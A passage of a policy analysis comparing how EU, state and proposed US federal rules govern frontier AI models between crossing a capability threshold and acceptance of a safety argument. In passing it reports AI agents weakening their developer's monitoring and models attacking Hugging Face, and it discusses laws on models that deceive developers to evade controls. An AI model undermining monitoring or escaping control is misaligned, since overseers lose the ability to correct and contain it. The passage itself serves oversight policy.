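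Congress's remedy would also work well for AI. Before releasing a model provisionally, a developer could be required to show that the remaining tests are funded and have started, and that it has named the results that would end the release.

### An expiry rule for AI

None of these industries has a timetable that would suit AI, but METR's reviews and OpenAI's four weeks with Astra give some idea of a realistic one. Suppose a company gets 60 days' permission to offer a model to selected users:

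- By day 30, it gives outside reviewers a complete draft of its safety argument.
- By day 44, the reviewers respond, which is as long as METR took for its first draft on Opus 4.6.
- By day 60, the company repairs any faults and someone with authority accepts or rejects the argument.

If nobody has accepted the argument by day 60, permission lapses. The company may ask for one 30-day extension, but the outside reviewers have to agree and publish their reasons. The company has to submit its argument by day 30, because otherwise it could hand it over in the last week and blame the reviewers for the delay. The reviewers need a deadline too, since a company shouldn't lose its permission because they were slow.

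Sixty days might be too short for a danger that nobody knows how to assess. Repeatedly extending permission would be the wrong response, because the interim period would have no end in the cases where the evidence is weakest. The company could instead keep studying the model on isolated machines, under a narrower permission that requires a simpler argument.

A deadline pressures reviewers to accept a poor argument, especially if expiry would be very disruptive. AI companies can keep that disruption fairly small. An operator who shuts down a platform loses all its output, but a developer can move customers back to the previous model, as policy 2.2 would have required if interim measures failed. This is much easier if the company keeps the older model running until reviewers accept the argument for the new one. The same applies to internal use, where the company's own agents and research tools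 may depend on the new model within weeks. If nobody can switch them back on day 60, interim permission will probably continue past its expiry date.

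## What current laws and government agreements require

No law in force at the end of 2026 gives a developer interim permission that expires on a set date. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but only California's has taken effect. The European Union's code of practice goes further, because companies that sign it promise not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. The White House relies on voluntary agreements.

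Legislators mostly tie these duties to the computing power used in training, which is much easier to measure than a dangerous capability. The law therefore usually applies to a developer well before its model crosses a capability threshold. The law leaves the developer to define that threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. A company planning a very large run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training has gone far, but it can continue training in the meantime.

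The Act requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

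#### The model report

A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The report is effectively a safety argument, since it has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, how much safety margin the company has left, and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold.

Under the Code, a signatory whose safety argument isn't finished may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the risks. For example, a company that released a model on Monday, March 1, 2027, could deliver the full report as late as March 22, ignoring public holidays.

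The three-week delay is a sensible concession for paperwork, since the company must already have decided that the risks are acceptable and be able to explain why. But the model is on sale during those weeks, while the AI Office has only the conclusion, without the supporting documentation. The AI Office doesn't have to approve either version before the release, so someone at the developer still decides whether to accept the safety argument.

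The Code is stricter about later changes. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously weakens its original justification, it must finish a new assessment before the change reaches customers. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months.

#### The duty not to proceed

Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before continuing. It may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

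As written, this covers the whole interim period, including training. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a company that can't tell whether the risks are acceptable hasn't determined that they are. Anthropic's 2025 policy contains a similar presumption.

The weakness is that each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria must use measurable risk tiers, and the company must estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office can see the criteria and estimates and object to them, but a company with lenient criteria would still seldom have to stop.

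#### Models used only inside the company

The Act is much weaker on models that never reach customers. It regulates companies that place models on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that the rules shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

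Signatories to the Code have to assess risks throughout the development of a model they plan to put on the market, so the Code covers early internal use of that model. It is less clear whether the Code covers a model that a company intends to keep for itself. If the model writes most of the software for a commercial product, or helps train that product, a regulator could argue that it is essential to the product. The company could answer that customers never use the model directly. If developers start keeping their strongest models internal, the Commission may have to settle this question fairly soon.

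#### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Act words this last power as a request, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

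Models that were already on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, as does the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. Some of the Illinois law's duties start only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

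The California, New York and Illinois laws follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". It lists a mandatory independent audit among the few features that Illinois added. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended Act follows California's template, which has no such ban.

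Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer.

#### Who has to do what

The template covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Only a handful of models exceed that today, though Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model must still report critical safety incidents, but its public report on the model only has to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

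The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that became the Illinois law, requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies to models that reach them, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The enacted version, *Public Act 104-0538*, keeps this last requirement. Neither text sets a standard that the safeguards must meet.

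The engrossed bill helps limit the marginal-risk argument. A developer may ignore the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the public source is something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore cite a textbook as the public source, but not a rival's chatbot, so Meta's "uniquely enable" test may need some adjustment.

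#### Reports on release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Because the report can be published at deployment, outsiders may have no chance to object before release. A summary also provides much less than a safety argument, since readers see the company's conclusions but little of the evidence.

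The definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate the model itself. A bank that uses a restricted model to find flaws in its own software is probably not evaluating the model, in which case the developer would owe a report before the first such partner started work, not just before general release. A company could argue that such early access is a trial, and the text is unclear on this point.

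#### Reports on internal use

A developer can use a model internally without publishing a report, because internal use does not count as deployment. But a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Staff can use the model before the state receives the summary.

Astra's interim period lasted 27 days, and Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its risk analysis. Either period could begin and end within the three months between summaries. The duty also applies only to assessments the company has made, so a company that does few of them has little to report.

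#### Reports on incidents

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill define such incidents narrowly, which limits the reports' value as early warnings. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

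The fourth category fits the interim period better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's two October cases, in which agents weakened its monitoring, come close to meeting this definition, but the company would still have had to decide whether the behaviour was deceptive and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

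The attack on Hugging Face probably fits none of the four, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. These laws therefore probably would not have required OpenAI to report the most serious known loss of control in 2026. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is harmed.

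#### Stopping a model, and penalties

Neither the engrossed Illinois bill nor SB 53 gives any official the power to halt training, internal use or release. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November to add emergency shutdown authority (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*), presumably because SB 53 lacks it.

From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers owners, offices and contact details but not safety, so the ban does not depend on whether the developer has finished its safety argument. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

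California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the main duties. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a frontier developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion. Publicity and lawsuits may well worry such a company more than the state penalties.

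#### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who gets unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describes any important deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

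An annual audit is useful because it gives an outsider a chance to discover that a company ignored its own rules. But the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The audit can also come many months after a release. If a company released a model without its required safeguards in February and was audited in December, the public could learn of it the following January, when the company might already have replaced the model twice.

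### Following a framework and having to wait

None of the three state laws directly requires a developer to wait for a safety argument, but a large developer must comply with its own framework. Releasing a model early therefore breaks the law if the developer committed in its framework not to release until reviewers accept a safety argument. A developer that committed only to "consider" delaying can still release the model after considering a delay.

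A developer can also choose which of its promises become enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If the voluntary policy makes a stricter promise, California probably cannot enforce it as part of the framework.

The promise may still matter because the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A company that publicly claimed to be holding a model back while quietly selling it to selected customers could violate this ban even if its compliance framework never mentioned a pause. The laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

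SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and it empowers public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach, arguing that rules made too early may entrench bad policies, while rules made too late leave people exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, takes a similar view. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

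In Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, Singer and colleagues observe that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. That makes the law easy to accept and gives careful companies some protection against less careful rivals. But the law also has the same gaps as the companies' commitments, most of which lack firm rules for the period between crossing a capability threshold and finishing the safety argument. Singer and colleagues want to go beyond SB 53, with a stronger system for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents to the government.

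#### Rewriting the framework during the interim period

A developer can change its own rule. If the change is material, California's law and the engrossed Illinois bill require the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Neither measure requires anyone's consent to the change or makes the old rule apply to models that have already crossed a threshold.

Suppose a company's framework forbids release until reviewers accept a safety argument:

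| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model crosses a capability threshold |
| 10 | The company changes its framework so that provisional safeguards are enough |
| 12 | It releases the model and publishes a transparency report |
| 40 | Last day to publish the new framework and the reasons for it |

Customers could be using the model for 28 days before the public learned why the rule had changed. The company runs some legal risk if it waits that long. The laws don't specify when a change takes effect, so an attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on day 12. Leaving the old version online while following a new one might also count as a misleading statement about compliance. A cautious company would publish the change on day 10 and could then release the model on day 12 with little legal risk.

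Companies would find it harder to escape a requirement in the EU by rewriting their frameworks. A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office its revised framework within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. More importantly, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes from the Act itself, so a company can't remove it by editing its framework. If the new criteria were plainly too lax, the Commission could conclude that the company was breaking the Act despite following its framework exactly.

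### Federal review before release

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, although members of Congress have introduced several bills. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) gives its title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

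The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. It also required officials to finish a framework for the reviews by August 1. A White House official told Semafor that they met the deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations of advanced models that were already under way. On August 4, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to explain the framework.

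The administration did not publish the framework before that meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers objected to the secrecy, since they had to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't seen. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has met the framework's terms.

For a company that takes part, the 30 days work like a short waiting period before release. Training and internal use can continue. The government can test the model, and operators of power grids or banks can repair flaws that it finds before attackers get access. But the company may decline to take part, and officials can't veto the release if they dislike the results. Bad results would put pressure on the company, and that may be enough in many cases because these companies want government contracts and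 goodwill.

A full thirty-day government review would also last about as long as a short interim period. If OpenAI had first given the government access to Astra on the day it announced that it couldn't rule out a threshold crossing, the review would have ended three days after the launch.

If a power company uses a frontier model during the 30 days of early access to repair its own systems, the developer has arguably deployed the model under the state definition. Its transparency report would then be due a month before general release, which would benefit the public, though probably nobody planned it.

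Federal standards can also change what the states enforce. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards. The engrossed Illinois bill extends this to federal guidance documents, provided they require comparable incident reports and independent audits. If the state designates such a document and a developer chooses to rely on it, breaking the federal standard becomes a violation of state law. Illinois could therefore penalize a developer for breaking a voluntary federal scheme, though a secret scheme would be poorly suited to designation.

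### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text calls for four layers of control:

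- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first layer is broader than the state laws in that it applies to training as well as release. The accord also calls for outsiders to assess whether the controls work, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance. Amodei compared the accord's provisions with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already committed to.

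The accord does not bind the companies or create new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no capability threshold and no rule about when a company should stop, so it offers little guidance on the interim period.

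#### The deadline for auditors

The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials from the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

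A company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, release a new model in January and receive the first findings in the summer. It is also odd that the hiring deadline falls a month before the standards that the audit would presumably use.

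The deadline is still useful because an auditor who is already under contract and has access can start work as soon as a model crosses a threshold, which would save some of the weeks that METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 took. Once a company has publicly announced an auditor, California's ban on misleading statements also gives it a legal reason not to exaggerate what that auditor does.

### The answers side by side

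| Instrument | What starts the duty | Reports and deadlines | What must wait | Who can order a stop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, for models placed on the EU market | Notification within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay | No fixed wait, but the developer must reduce systemic risks | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
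| EU Code, safety chapter (voluntary to sign) | As above, for signatories | Model report by release, or an interim report then and the full one within 15 business days | Training, use and release, if the company has not found the risks acceptable | The Commission, under the Act | None of its own; the Act's fines apply if the company breaks the Act |
| California, SB 53 (binding) | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries about every three months; incidents within 15 days | Only what the company's own framework requires | No official under the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |
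| New York, RAISE Act (binding from January 1, 2027) | Same template as California | Same template, with incidents within 72 hours | Only what the company's own framework requires | No official under the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (binding from January 1, 2027, partly from 2028) | Same template as California | Same template, with incidents within 72 hours and a yearly audit from 2028 | What the company's own framework requires; all work in the state until it files ownership and contact details | No official under the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
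| Federal order of June 2026 (voluntary) | A model counts as covered under criteria left to the NSA director | 30 days' access before release | Release, for companies that take part | Nobody | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signing it | Auditor, team and timetable by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Nothing | Nobody outside the company | None |

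## What proposed US laws would require

Several bills in Congress would give federal officials a general power to stop a developer from training, using or releasing a dangerous frontier model. None had become law by December 5, 2026. This year's bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats, who lead most of these efforts, take control of Congress that month (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

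| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Introduced July 23 and sent to two House committees |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Put forward without Obernolte, who is still in talks with her |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft published December 2 |
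| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Introduced July 23 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |

The dates for MONITOR and SAFE come from press releases carried by Targeted News Service, and those for H.R. 9925 come from LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, in mid-September, senators thought none of the rival Senate bills was advancing.

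The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE are the most serious proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what a developer may do while its model is still being evaluated. The developer might be allowed to proceed as long as it reports, or until it is ordered to stop, or it might have to wait for a fixed time or for approval.

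### Proceeding and reporting

For most of the interim period, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer carry on. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version describes three tiers of duties, each added to the one before:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
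- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed outside body that judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

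The spending test is better than the state laws' revenue test because a start-up could spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model before it had many customers.

A developer wouldn't have to finish any of these steps before it trains a model or lets staff use it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the framework to cover how the company decides whether to deploy a model and use it internally, but the company would choose the rule. As under the state laws, a company that promises in its framework to wait would have to keep that promise, and one that changes its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons. The federal fine would be much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day.

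The July version would also fill a large gap in the states' incident reporting rules, because it counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

The IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Anthropic's current policy and has the same weakness, since a large enough benefit can justify a large risk. However, an outsider makes the judgement, and the regulator must revoke the IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make.

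A developer could still try a marginal-risk argument, that a rival's chatbot already offers the same help with a weapon. The bill counts such help as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available". But a separate exclusion for public information, like the one in the engrossed Illinois bill, doesn't count another foundation model as the public source. The exclusion suggests that Congress would not accept the argument, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt by using the same wording in both places.

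*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", which fairly describes its ordinary duties. Trahan's revision also has no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues observe, so a developer could still meet most of the bill's duties by describing its own practices.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require only monitoring. According to a press release from Congressman Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The bill responds to the July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Monitoring would help because Anthropic is currently almost the only source of evidence about its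 own acceleration, but it wouldn't by itself delay a model.

### Proceeding unless ordered to stop

Besides imposing reporting duties, the July version of FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

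The procedure has several steps:

1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
4. A final order needs a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
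5. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Each order would have to specify what must stop and what the developer must do before resuming, details that most companies' promises to pause lack. A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for a single violation would be about 7% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted, though its executives would probably worry more about prosecution.

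A provisional order alone could have covered all 27 days of Astra's interim period, and a final order issued on the provisional order's last day would extend the stop to 135 days. But these time limits protect the developer, which may resume when an order expires even if nobody has accepted the safety argument. If interim permission had an expiry date, the developer would instead have to stop on that date.

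The burden of proof matters even more, because during the interim a developer often can't show that its model is safe and officials can't show that it is dangerous. OpenAI's announcement in August that it couldn't rule out that the Critical threshold had been crossed would probably not have been enough to show an imminent catastrophic risk. Under FRONTIER, OpenAI could have continued training, using and preparing to release Astra, and the Secretary's silence would have counted as consent.

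The emergency power would probably be available well before the ordinary duties apply. The summary mentions no delay for it, and federal laws normally take effect when the president signs them. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for frameworks and IVOs, and large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework. If the president signed a reintroduced version on March 1, 2027, the rules would be due by August 28 of that year and the first frameworks on March 1, 2028, at the earliest. Until the regulator licensed some IVOs, the Secretary would have to learn of dangers in other ways.

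The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI can already stop the output of its research workloads in 35 seconds, so the technical requirement may not be difficult to meet for a model on a company's own servers, but the switch would not stop someone from running a stolen copy of the weights.

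### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft uses almost the same measure of harm as FRONTIER. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. FRONTIER's list is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

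The larger difference is who can order a stop. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case of its own, even if an independent evaluator had already found an imminent risk. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

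Suppose an evaluator finishes an assessment on Monday and finds an imminent danger. Both proposals would require the report to reach Commerce by Thursday. FRONTIER would let the Secretary stop the model that day and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could presumably stay in use until a judge ruled, which might take days even if the judge treated the case as urgent.

Hashim lists several other criticisms:

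- Evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
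- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.
- The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

For the last reason, Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. This is plausible. State courts have no statute written for this purpose, but a judge might still grant an order under general law. The draft would remove that option and replace it with a federal one that is difficult to use.

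Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's. These matter during the interim period, when a model is still inside the company. A good containment rule would have helped in several of this year's incidents.

Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had been promoting to lawmakers since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

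Anthropic has a reason to want a court involved. Hashim says "a capricious executive branch" has targeted the company, and an official who can shut down a model overnight could use that power to punish a company the administration dislikes. But FRONTIER addresses this danger with less risk to safety. Its orders expire, the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and Congress receives a copy of each one. A further compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a week.

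### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would go well beyond the draft. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits", and pacing the frontier of AI. The law would also let the government block risky training.

The speed limits are meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems with little human input. A developer with a new model much stronger than its existing ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next model.

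Unlike a capability threshold, this trigger depends on how much stronger the model is, so the wait would begin even if nobody had found a dangerous ability. That avoids a dispute over whether the model has crossed a threshold, though a law would need a measure of "much stronger" that companies could not easily game. The restriction would cover only one kind of internal use. A developer could continue to train with its older models, and the wait alone would not stop it from releasing the new one to customers.

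The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out exempts safety and security work, and a wait set by law needs the same exemption for the same reasons. But once the exemption is in a statute, someone outside the company has to decide what counts as safety work. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline would be well placed to decide because they could see the work.

Amodei argues for slowing AI development but not stopping it. He believes the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He now thinks they need more time to make those choices well. He rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects large benefits from the technology, and still thinks companies can build it safely. He also admits that Anthropic accelerates the field by staying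 ahead to influence its rivals. A legally required wait would reduce this problem somewhat, since those rivals would have to wait too.

A wait slows progress more if it applies more often. If "much stronger" means a fourfold rise in effective compute, which was Anthropic's old trigger for a full round of tests, a company would reach that point every 142 days at the 2018–2024 growth rate. A 60-day wait would then take up 42% of the time between one such model and the next, and a 90-day wait would take up 63%. At the fastest rate estimated earlier, effective compute quadruples in 72 days, so the next model would arrive before a 90-day wait ended. The wait would itself slow this growth, so the real overlap would be smaller.

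Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, presumably because developers would have to wait again with each new generation. Gould and Bostock consider this delay short, and it is short if the aim is to give society years to prepare. But an extra month or two with each model would make a large difference to evaluators. If they finished a first draft as quickly as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6, a 60-day wait would leave more than six weeks for follow-up questions and repairs.

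The proposed waiting period, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, would end after a set number of days, so the developer could go ahead if the regulator did nothing. The law would therefore need a separate power to extend the wait if tests went badly.

### Waiting for approval

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause catastrophic harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would have banned release and such use if an unreasonable risk remained.

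Under SB 1047, developers would have accepted their own safety arguments without needing state approval for a model, at the risk of a lawsuit. The bill's ban would have covered ordinary internal use, which no US law in force restricts in this way. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which includes neither SB 1047's duties before training nor its ban.

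The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would test the systems, including by trying to find vulnerabilities, and would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. The fine for non-compliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

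#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would examine the models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would be considerably stricter than that approach's published terms, which are voluntary.

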